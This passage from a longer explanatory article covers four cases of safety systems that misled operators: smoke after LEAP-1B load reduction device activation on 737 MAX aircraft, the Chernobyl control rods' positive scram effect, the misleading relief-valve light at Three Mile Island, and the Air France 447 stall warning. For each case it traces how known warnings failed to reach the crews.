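The board believed that, despite the ice, both engines would probably have kept running if the crew had throttled the right one back far enough and the left one had stayed at its original thrust. The aircraft could then have returned to the airport.

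In April 1992 the FAA ordered the flight manual changed to warn pilots that a surge could activate ATR and to tell them to disconnect the autothrottle first. SAS added ATR to its own manual. The Swedish board also wanted airlines that did not use the noise procedure to be able to turn the function off.

### The LEAP-1B's load reduction device

The LEAP-1B engine on the 737 MAX has a different kind of protection, which is mechanical rather than software-based. CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and Safran Aircraft Engines, makes the engine. If a bird breaks a fan blade, the fan becomes unbalanced and shakes the engine and the wing. At a set load, the load reduction device gives way and disconnects the fan from the rest of the engine, which reduces the vibration. Pilots do not control the device. FlightGlobal reports that it also saves weight, because the engine would otherwise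 need sturdier parts to withstand an unbalanced fan.

As a side effect, tubes that supply oil to the engine come loose when the device gives way, according to the NTSB findings quoted in AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*. Oil then enters the compressor upstream of the ports that supply air to the people on board. The hot compressor turns the oil into smoke, and the ventilation system carries the smoke into the aircraft.

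Where the smoke goes depends on which engine the bird hits. The European regulator, EASA, explains in *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025) that the cockpit gets its air mainly from the left engine, while the cabin gets air from both. A valve shuts off the air from the damaged engine once the engine's core slows below 62% of its rated speed. If the core keeps turning faster than that, the smoke continues until the pilots shut the engine down or close off the air coming from it.

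### The two Southwest flights

On 5 March 2023, a Southwest Airlines 737 MAX 8 hit birds after leaving Havana, and a turkey vulture went into the right engine. Smoke filled the cabin. The crew returned to Havana and evacuated the aircraft, and one passenger was slightly hurt. Boeing's safety review board decided the event was not a safety concern, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

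On 20 December, Southwest flight 554 had just taken off from New Orleans with 139 people on board when its left engine sucked in a bald eagle. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes violent shaking, a fire warning, and then acrid white smoke in the cockpit. The first officer could not see the captain clearly. The captain could barely read his instruments and thought he might have to fly by the head-up display, a transparent screen in his line of sight. The smoke began to clear quickly after the first officer pulled the engine's fire switch, which also closes the air valve.

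Judging by the flight recorder data, the valve probably closed by itself about 15 seconds after the bird strike, when the engine core slowed below the threshold. That was too late to keep the cockpit clear. The pilots estimated that smoke filled it within five seconds of appearing, according to the NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026). It was daylight and the weather was good. The captain, who was qualified to check other pilots, said the situation would have been extremely challenging at night or in cloud.

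US rules did not require Southwest to report the incident to the NTSB, because no debris had burst out of the engine's side and there had been no fire in flight. The NTSB did not begin investigating until the FAA told it about the incident in November 2024, eleven months after it happened.

### From the bulletin to the cockpit

In January 2024 Boeing told the FAA that the New Orleans incident did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, but reversed that position three days later. In February it sent crews a bulletin on the effects of the device and advised them, if they faced engine trouble and smoke together, to start with the checklist for engine fire or severe damage, which isolates the damaged engine. Boeing later added this advice to the quick reference handbook and expanded the description of the system in the pilots' manual.

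FAA staff disagreed about whether this was enough. In October 2024 an agency safety panel proposed that crews take off with the air supply from the left engine shut off, which would have kept the smoke out of the cockpit even if the pilots had never heard of the device. Another group, which had the final say, thought the change would add to pilots' workload and could create new hazards. In November the FAA announced it would not require immediate action.

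The NTSB was less confident that the information had reached pilots. In June 2025, its *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* urgently recommended that the FAA make sure airlines told their crews about the New Orleans incident and Boeing's new instructions. The NTSB did so because investigators had talked to several 737 pilots and concluded that some "may not be fully aware" of the two incidents despite the updates, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*.

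A few conversations cannot show how many pilots had missed the news, but they were a better test of what pilots knew than checking whether the bulletin existed. Other evidence also suggests that some pilots had missed the news. Officials of a pilots' association told the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who published an audit in April 2026, that some pilots might not be aware of the device's effects. In July 2025 EASA advised airlines to tell crews which aircraft in their fleets had the device.

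Pilots who had read all the available material could still be unprepared for smoke in the cockpit. The captain of flight 554 said that classroom discussion of smoke had not prepared him for the surprise and the adrenaline. In May 2026 the NTSB reported that US airlines did not have to include a simulated smoke emergency in pilots' checks. When instructors did include one, they only told the crew that the cockpit was filling with smoke. The NTSB had tried masks with clouded lenses in a simulator, and it asked the FAA to work with the industry on realistic training.

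Boeing and CFM are developing software that would detect when the device has activated and close the air valve without waiting for the engine to slow down or for a pilot to act. In mid-2025 they expected to finish it in the first quarter of 2026. The inspector general's audit then projected that it would be finished later in 2026 and installed across the fleet by mid-2028. Neither company appears to have announced the software's approval by early December 2026. US airlines were flying 612 MAX aircraft with these engines in May 2025. The audit noted no further activations of the device as of January 2026.

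## Chernobyl: a shutdown system that could first raise the reactor's power

Every operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine knew the emergency shutdown button, because crews also used it for ordinary shutdowns. At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, during a test at Unit 4, an operator pressed it to send the control rods into the reactor and stop the chain reaction. Three seconds later, instruments signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. Within about ten seconds, two explosions destroyed the reactor. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counts 31 deaths as an immediate consequence.

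Under some conditions, the control rods at Chernobyl increased the reactor's power during the first seconds of their descent in an emergency shutdown, or scram. This is called the positive scram effect. The institutes responsible for the reactor had known about it for more than two years, but the crew had not.

### How the rods worked

Unit 4 was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet reactor with a core 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres wide. Graphite in the core slowed neutrons so that they split uranium nuclei more readily. Water flowed up through the fuel channels and boiled, and the steam drove the turbines. The reactor had 211 rods that absorbed neutrons, and all but 24 entered from above, each in its own water-filled channel.

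Water also absorbs neutrons, so raising a rod would have had less effect if water had filled the space it left. The designers therefore hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, below the absorbing part of most rods. This graphite section, called a displacer, kept the water out of that space when the rod was raised.

The displacer was 4.5 metres long, which was shorter than the core. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a fully raised rod had its absorber above the core and its displacer in the middle, with a column of water at each end:

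1.25 m of water + 4.5 m of graphite + 1.25 m of water = 7 m

As the rod came down, the absorber replaced water at the top of the core, so more neutrons were absorbed there. Graphite replaced water at the bottom, which reduced absorption in that part of the channel. The rods moved at only 0.4 metres per second because they fitted closely in their channels and the water slowed them. The graphite took about three seconds to push out the bottom column of water, and a full insertion took 18 seconds.

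The total amount of absorbing material in the channel increased as soon as the rod moved. But an absorber can remove only the neutrons that reach it. If most of the neutrons were near the bottom of the core, losing the water there could reduce absorption by more than the absorber arriving at the top increased it.

A 1965 draft design specified absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core. Later versions shortened both. A Soviet state commission put the final length of the absorber at 5 metres, though the design institute gave it as 6.2 metres in 1984.

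### Why the effect grew when the rods were out

In a chain reaction, neutrons split nuclei, which release more neutrons. Reactivity is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Power is steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative.

More than 99% of the neutrons emerge the instant a nucleus splits. The rest, about 0.65% in fresh uranium fuel, come from the fragments, typically seconds later. This share is the delayed neutron fraction, written β. When reactivity is positive but below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so power usually rises slowly enough for control systems to respond. Above β, the instant neutrons are enough on their own, and power can multiply many times within a second. Engineers therefore often express reactivity in multiples of β.

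Steam was the other danger in an RBMK. It absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, while the graphite slows neutrons whether or not there is water in the channels. More boiling could therefore raise the power, which would cause more boiling. The designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise by 2β and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations gave a rise of 5β.

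Withdrawing nearly all the rods made both problems worse. Each fully raised rod with a displacer left a column of water at the bottom of the core, and the shutdown button started all these rods moving at once. A rod already well into the core had no such column beneath it, and its absorber began to remove neutrons immediately. With fewer absorbers in the core, the water also did more of the absorbing, so turning it into steam had a larger effect.

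According to calculations made after the accident, the shutdown system reduced reactivity strongly when the core held the equivalent of 30 rods. With 15, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds, and with seven, it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### The measurements of 1983 and the letters that followed

Engineers measured the effect in November and December 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the RBMK, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity. It expected a more thorough analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. The institute wanted new rods without the lower water column and, until they were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

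The reactor's design institute, NIKIET, sent its own letter on 2 February 1984, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in English translation. According to the letter, moving one manual control rod down from the top at Ignalina had added as much as 0.01β of reactivity. Lowering four automatic control rods had added 0.03β, as had lowering 24 emergency rods together. Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 had earlier shown slightly smaller effects.

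These figures were far below 1β, and the letter called the effect a known phenomenon. It also reported that dropping all the rods together had never raised reactivity, because dozens of them were usually partway into the core and cancelled the effect. This was true of the tests, but they did not show that the same would hold in a reactor with almost no rods partway in.

A reader could have made two rough estimates for such a reactor. If each of the 139 manual rods had added 0.01β, the total would have been about 1.4β. Scaling up from the 24 emergency rods to all 187 rods that entered from above gives only about 0.2β. Neither estimate is reliable, because the effect depended on where the neutrons were, but the difference between them was a good reason to do a proper calculation. The Soviet commission later assumed that the designers had known about the defect but had not calculated its possible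 effects.

NIKIET proposed several remedies:

- allow no more than 150 fully withdrawn rods in an RBMK-1000, with the others at least half a metre into the core
- lengthen the joint between absorber and displacer, so that no water remained under the displacer inside the core
- use rods without displacers, in channels cooled by a thin film of water
- reduce the height of the core to 6 metres

None of these changes reached Chernobyl's Unit 4 before the accident. The limit of 150 would have been weak protection anyway, because operators could still leave the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, who was in charge of the test, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that a new rod design was ready in December 1984. According to the IAEA report, people had widely believed the dangerous conditions would never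 arise, and the matter had apparently been forgotten.

The designers had also received earlier warnings. In November 1975, an accident damaged a reactor of the same type at Leningrad after its crew had run it with too few rods in the core. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but in 1976 an investigating commission recommended a faster shutdown system. Dyatlov writes that the commission also wanted the rods redesigned. Chernobyl's operators did not learn the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

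### What reached the plant and the regulator

NIKIET's mailing list included the directors of four nuclear plants, including Viktor Brukhanov at Chernobyl, so the plant's management probably received a description of the effect two years before the accident. But anyone who read it would have learned of a small effect that the designers were already dealing with. The letter contained no warning that pressing the shutdown button could cause a surge in power, so readers would have had to work out the danger themselves, as with the SAS manuals. Nobody changed the operating instructions or explained the danger to the crews.

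Operators had also seen signs of the effect. Dyatlov writes that alarms for high and fast-rising power had sometimes sounded after earlier emergency shutdowns. Crews thought the alarms were false because nobody could explain them and the automatic power recorder responded too slowly to show a brief surge. Dyatlov had reason to defend the operators, but a 1987 Kurchatov Institute report also criticised the power ministry for paying too little attention to repeated unusual alarms of this kind.

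Soviet rules required designers to list every way a reactor departed from the safety regulations, which should have given the regulator another chance to catch the fault. The documents for Unit 4 contained no such list, although the rods violated a rule that the shutdown button must stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably. The regulators approved the documents in 1975. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

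### Why operators misunderstood the minimum number of rods

Chernobyl's instructions set a minimum for the operating reactivity margin, which is the absorption of all the control rods in the core, including those only partly inserted, expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. At full power, the margin was supposed to be at least 26 to 30 rods. Running with fewer than 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the crew had to shut the reactor down immediately.

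The crew thought the minimum margin was meant to keep power evenly spread. In such a large core, one region could heat up while another cooled, and operators needed some rods in the core to correct the imbalance. In an earlier article in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov writes that the limits were added to the rules after the Leningrad accident, and that staff at every RBMK plant understood them this way. The reactor's documents did not mention that if the margin was too low, the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power.

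The instructions supported the crew's reading, since they did not list the margin among the important operating parameters or mention it in the section on planned shutdowns. A design document for later units at Chernobyl allowed a reactor to run below the usual minimum for up to three days with the chief engineer's permission, and banned operation only below 10 rods.

The control room was also poorly equipped to enforce the rule. It had no alarm for a low margin, and the reactor did not shut down automatically when the margin fell too far. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for a full cycle of measurements. On the morning before the accident, it showed a margin of 13.2 rods but had left 12 automatic rods out of the calculation.

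The rule was also the opposite of what operators would expect, because raising a rod normally leaves more absorber available for a shutdown. Operators of other reactors, including the Soviet WWER type, could withdraw the rods completely.

Worse, operators were supposed to respond to a low margin by shutting down the reactor. An operator who found a margin of seven rods and followed this instruction would have used the system that had become dangerous. The Soviet commission described how a crew could reach a low margin without breaking any rule. After an automatic reduction from full power, the margin could fall from 26 rods to below 15 in about an hour, and shutting down could then cause the same accident.

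### The last hour

The test was meant to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat. At 00:28, as the crew switched from one control system to another, power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, for reasons investigators never established.

At low power, xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. The operators withdrew more rods to compensate and had stabilised the reactor at 200 megawatts by about 01:00. Dyatlov decided this was enough for the test. Xenon was concentrated in the middle of the core, so the top and bottom behaved almost like two separate reactors. Engineers later calculated a margin of six to eight rods from data stored at 01:22:30, but nobody in the control room had this figure at the time.

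At 01:23:04 the crew closed the steam valves to the turbine, and the four pumps that the turbine was powering began to slow. Thirty-six seconds later the operator pressed the shutdown button. Fuel overheated in the lower part of the core and burst its channels. The reactor's enclosure could withstand the steam from only two burst channels, and the pressure lifted the structure above the core and jammed the control rods about halfway down.

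### The official account and its revision

In August 1986, Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the crew had caused the accident through "an extremely improbable combination of violations" of the rules. They did not mention the fault in the rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, found their account plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it.

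Soviet specialists had already identified the design's role in the accident. On 1 May, five days after the accident, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, A. P. Alexandrov, blaming the rods and the effect of steam, and on 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. A group of experts from the power ministry reached a similar conclusion by the end of the month. But at two meetings chaired by Alexandrov in June, a government council on nuclear power attributed the accident to the crew's errors alone.

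Analysts abroad had to work out the missing explanation themselves. Some found from the data presented in Vienna that steam alone could not easily account for such a fast rise in power, and suggested that the rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

INSAG revised its account in 1992 in INSAG-7. INSAG-7 reprinted two Soviet investigations from 1991, including one by the state commission led by N. A. Shteynberg. Several actions described as violations in 1986 turned out not to have been violations.

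| Subject | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it. | No rule forbade it, though one should have. |
| The drop to 30 megawatts | The operator made an error. | The cause is unknown. |
| Disabling the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required the step at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
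| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | The crew broke the rules. | The chief engineer could authorise it, and it did not affect the accident. |
| Too low a reactivity margin | The crew broke the rules. | The crew broke the rules, but the danger was much greater than they knew. |

INSAG still thought the crew had acted badly by changing the test on the spot, even though the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. Even rods of a sound design would have acted too slowly from their fully raised positions. The criticism of the crew is fair, but they had no reason to expect a shutdown to raise the power. The Shteynberg commission contrasted the Soviet response with that of American designers, who had not tried to blame the operators after the Three Mile Island accident.

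### Did the shutdown start the surge?

INSAG-7 concluded that steam had probably begun to add reactivity as the pumps slowed, and that the rods then probably contributed decisively. The Shteynberg commission thought the shutdown had started the surge. In both explanations, steam greatly amplified the surge once it began.

The recorded data support the commission's finding that power did not increase before the button was pressed. Water flow fell by only 10% to 15% while the pumps slowed, and the automatic controls could compensate for the extra steam. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute had compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data, and only the one involving the displacers did not conflict with them.

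Computer models gave less certain support. The other Soviet investigation in INSAG-7 simulated the shutdown with three models. Power rose to 3.5 times its initial level in one, about 9 times in another and about 80 times in the third. None reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. A 1990 analysis by NIKIET, which had designed the rods, found that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, so something else, such as a disturbance in the pumps, must have contributed.

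The commission replied that the results depended heavily on the starting conditions. In one study, changing the initial distribution of power by 20% raised the number of fuel assemblies that reached a critical temperature from 5 to 40. Damage to three or four assemblies would have been enough to destroy the reactor.

Dyatlov wrote his reply to INSAG-7 after serving nearly four years in prison over the accident. He objected to the claim that the shutdown had merely contributed to the accident, and said the crew had calmly pressed the button to turn the reactor off at the end of the test. The commission could not establish why they had pressed it. Dyatlov also pointed out that the instruments recorded times only to the nearest second, so almost four seconds could have passed between the button press and the alarms, which would reduce the mismatch with the models.

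He also rejected the suggestion that the crew had made the reactor unstable by withdrawing too many rods. Citing a 1993 article, he calculated that going from 15 rods to eight had added 0.14 percentage points of reactivity to a steam effect that was already 2.5% to 3%. Most of that effect came from the age of the fuel and the removal of fixed absorbers, which the operators had not chosen. This is a good answer on the effect of steam, but it does not address the fact that withdrawing the rods also left more water for the displacers to push out.

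Dyatlov was probably right that the shutdown started the surge, but he went too far when he called the design the sole cause. He admitted that the crew had overlooked the falling margin, and the commission largely blamed the severity of the accident on the drop in power at 00:28 and the decision to raise it again.

INSAG-7 declined to settle whether the defect was the final trigger, on the ground that it was unacceptable either way. That is enough to decide whether to replace the rods, but judging the crew requires knowing the order of events. If the shutdown started the surge, cancelling the test at the last moment would not have saved the reactor, because the crew would still have had to shut it down.

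### The modified rods

The Soviet authorities announced the main safety measures for the remaining RBMKs less than six weeks after the accident. One was to stop operators from raising the rods all the way. Keeping the rods inserted 1.2 metres into the core removed almost all the water beneath the displacers, and required only adjusting the switches that limited the rods' movement.

Engineers later fitted new rods that had longer absorbers and left no water column at the bottom of the core, and they cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added a separate system of 24 fast rods that enter the core in less than 2.5 seconds and remove more than 2β of reactivity. Tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 confirmed its performance.

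Other changes reduced the effect of steam. Plants installed 80 to 90 fixed absorbers in each core and began switching to more highly enriched fuel. The normal reactivity margin rose to between 43 and 48 rods, and operators had to shut the reactor down if it fell to 30. Operators could now see the current margin on a control room display. The rules also banned steady operation below 700 megawatts.

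## Indicators that did not mean what crews believed: Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to drain from the reactor. A light in the control room had gone out, so the operators thought the valve had closed. The leak continued for more than two hours, and the core suffered severe damage. Very little radiation reached the public, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress.

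Unlike the Chernobyl crew, who had no up-to-date figure for the rod margin, the crew at Three Mile Island could easily see their indicator, but it measured something other than what they thought.

### The valve and its light

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core without boiling. Operators control the pressure using the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling loop that holds steam above water. If the pressure rose too far at Three Mile Island, a pilot-operated relief valve at the top of this tank opened and let steam out. If the relief valve leaked, operators could close the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

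The "pilot" was a small valve that controlled the large one. An electric current through a coil, or solenoid, opened the small valve, and the reactor's pressure then opened the large one. When the current stopped, both should have closed. The light in the control room was on only while the solenoid had current, so it showed which signal the valve had received. Operators had no direct indication of whether the large valve had moved.

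The plant had installed the light only a year earlier, after the relief valve stuck open. The light showed whether the control system had sent the closing signal, but not whether the valve had responded. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, did not include the valve in its quality reviews. Federal rules required such reviews only for equipment classed as "safety-related", which the valve was not.

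### From the stuck valve to the block valve

The accident probably began with a fault in equipment that purified the plant's water. The reactor's cooling loop could no longer get rid of its heat, so the pressure rose. Within seconds the relief valve opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure soon fell to the point where the valve should have closed. The current to the solenoid stopped and the light went out, but the valve stayed open.

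About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing replacement water into the reactor. A few minutes later, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had learned to keep that level within set limits. If the tank filled completely, it would lose its steam cushion, and the pressure would become hard to control.

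Operators also used this level to judge how much water the reactor held, since no gauge measured the water around the core. A rising level usually meant more water, but this leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer and towards the open valve, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

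With the valve open and little water coming in, much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The crew finally closed the block valve at about 6:20 a.m.

Several other readings should have made the operators doubt the light. The pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve was hot, usually a sign that steam is escaping. However, the operators had come to see this heat as normal. The President's Commission found that the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. The plant's own procedure required the crew to close the block valve at that temperature, but nobody had done so. Nor had anyone given the operators adequate information about how hot the pipe should be after the valve opened.

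The falling pressure was another sign, because it did not fit with a reactor that was filling with water. The control panel showed the pressure and temperature, but the operators had to infer from them that the cooling water was turning to steam. They had to do this while more than 100 alarms went off, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

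### Davis-Besse and the warnings that followed

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There too, the pressure fell while the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water, apparently because they relied on the level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

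Both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, investigated. At least three people then put the danger in writing:

- A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions.
- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make mistakes in an incident of this kind.
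- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, analysed how operators might respond to a rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to reply.

According to the President's Commission, neither the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, nor the NRC passed any of this on to the utilities before the accident. Babcock & Wilcox had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

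The commission thought that heeding the engineer's warning, issued 13 months earlier, could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but Metropolitan Edison would still have had to get the warning to its operators, and it handled such reports badly. The people who screened news from other plants had no nuclear background. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on the subject.

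### How much the light mattered

The light led the operators to leave the leak open, and the water level led them to cut off the water that would have replaced what was leaking out. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the emergency pumps had kept running at full flow, so a crew misled only by the light would have had a minor incident.

A light that showed the valve's real position would probably have prevented the damage even if the crew had still misread the water level, because it would have given them a reason to close the block valve within minutes. At Davis-Besse, the operators misread the level but closed the block valve early enough to avoid harm, although the reactor's low power also helped.

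The water level reading was a more fundamental problem than the valve light. Crews at two plants had misread the level in the same way, and a better light would not have helped with a leak elsewhere at the top of the pressurizer.

The President's Commission put more weight on the operators' training than on either instrument. The training was adequate for normal operation but had not prepared them for serious accidents, and the written procedures were confusing enough to be read as supporting what they did. Other investigations had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but wanted to explain why they had acted that way.

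The commission's explanation was partly that the whole industry had concentrated on the wrong accident. Regulators and designers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe, which equipment must handle automatically because people cannot react in time. A small leak develops slowly, so operators have time to help or to make things worse. A 1974 federal study had shown that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could be just as damaging. American plants had run for a combined total of more than 400 years by the time of the accident, and the commission thought the study's figures meant that an accident like this one was to be expected. The NRC had made no systematic use of the study.

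The commission concluded that, given all these deficiencies, such an accident was eventually inevitable. Its claim is narrower than the one Perrow drew from the same accident, because people can correct poor training and confusing procedures.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers did not find the wreckage until April 2011. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The cockpit displays showed false speeds for about a minute at most.

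The A330's flight control software normally keeps the angle of attack below the point at which the wing stalls, even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the computers rejected the speed measurements, the pilots lost this protection and had only a stall warning. A recorded voice repeated "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket, and a general warning light came on. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack.

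The warning sounded when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold. But if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated every angle-of-attack reading as invalid, and the warning could not sound. The sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so the designers included this rule to prevent false alarms. The rule is sensible for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground.

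Flight 447 was moving much faster than 60 knots when the rule took effect. In the last recorded data, it was travelling forward over the ground at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. The probes faced forward, but the air was meeting the aircraft from steeply below, so the measured speed was far too low.

The stall warning did the opposite of what a pilot would expect. With the nose held high, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, so the angle-of-attack readings became invalid and the warning stopped. If the pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the measured speeds rose and the readings became valid again. The warning then restarted because the angle was still far above the threshold. If he pulled the nose back up, the warning stopped.

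The captain had gone to rest shortly before the probes froze, leaving two copilots at the controls.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot who is flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:10 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and again for less than half a second at 02:10:13. |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
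| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, at about 37,500 feet. The copilot flying sets full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 02:11:06 | All the speed displays are correct again and show 185 knots. |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. |
| About 02:11:45 | The warning stops after 54 seconds. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
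| About 02:12:17 | The copilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again and the warning returns. |
| 02:12:52 and 02:13:52 | The warning sounds again, and each time the copilot pulls the nose up. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The stall warning came back ten times after it first stopped. The BEA linked two of these occasions to the copilot pulling the nose up, but it did not establish that he was trying to stop the warning.

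### Why the crew did not act for 54 seconds

The 60-knot rule cannot explain the stall itself. The stall warning worked correctly for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The crew applied full thrust, possibly in response to the warning, but recovery required lowering the nose.

Other crews had reacted similarly. The BEA reviewed 17 earlier events in which crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions, and found that many of the crews who heard the stall warning had thought it inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing. At cruising altitude, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold, so turbulence can briefly set off the warning without endangering the aircraft. A pilot who does not know this may conclude that the warning is unreliable. The manuals did not describe how the warning worked or give its thresholds.

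In November 2003, probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots pulled the nose up, as on flight 447. But when the stall warning sounded, they responded correctly by pushing the nose firmly down, and the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

The two copilots on flight 447 had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the stall warning, and had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. A separate alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the continuous stall warning. The copilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. Pilots learn to fear excessive speed, and some of Air France's training material wrongly associated excessive speed with shaking, which occurs in an A330 only as it approaches a stall.

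The flight director may also have encouraged him to pull up. This pair of crossbars on the main display shows pilots where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the computers rejected the speed measurements and reappeared when two measurements agreed. By the time the continuous warning started, the bars were indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The crew never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which required them to switch the flight director off.

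They might have done so if the aircraft had displayed the cause of the trouble. The flight control computers had a check for blocked probes, and this check had changed the control mode. But the screen that listed faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and stall protection. None of its messages mentioned the speed measurements.

### How much the 60-knot rule mattered

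False speed readings had already interfered with the stall warning before the aircraft stalled. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) and is higher at low speed. When the probes froze, the false low speeds probably raised this threshold suddenly to about 10 degrees and cut off the first warnings. The BEA calculated that with correct speeds the warning would have lasted until about 02:10:15, stopped, and sounded again for two seconds. The crew heard only two short bursts, which were easier to dismiss as false, at a time when a small correction would have been enough to prevent the stall.

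The 60-knot rule took effect only at the end of the 54 seconds, so its importance depends on whether anyone could still have saved the aircraft. The BEA thought it was doubtless already too late when the captain came back. In its 2026 ruling on the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal cited experts who believed the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude at that moment.

If those experts were right, the rule did harm. The captain had not seen how the stall began, and the warning stopped within seconds of his arrival. The BEA believed that its stopping and starting made it harder for him to understand the situation. If the BEA was right about the altitude, the rule made little difference to the outcome. Either way, the design was dangerous because it could turn off the warning in a deep stall. The BEA suggested that a warning that always stayed active might be better.

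The icing was already a known problem. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the probes with a newer model, and the airline had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. EASA had reviewed earlier incidents and chosen not to make the change compulsory. Airbus, Air France and the authorities considered the danger under control because there was a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but crews in the earlier incidents had rarely used it. As after Davis-Besse, people had studied the equipment failure but had not taught other pilots the lesson from the crews' response.

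### The conviction of Airbus and Air France

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each company €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019, but the appeal court sent it to trial in 2021.

A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. It ruled that they had been imprudent but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), but then appealed against the acquittal.

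The appeal court held that the companies' negligence had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. Its list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), contains four for Airbus:

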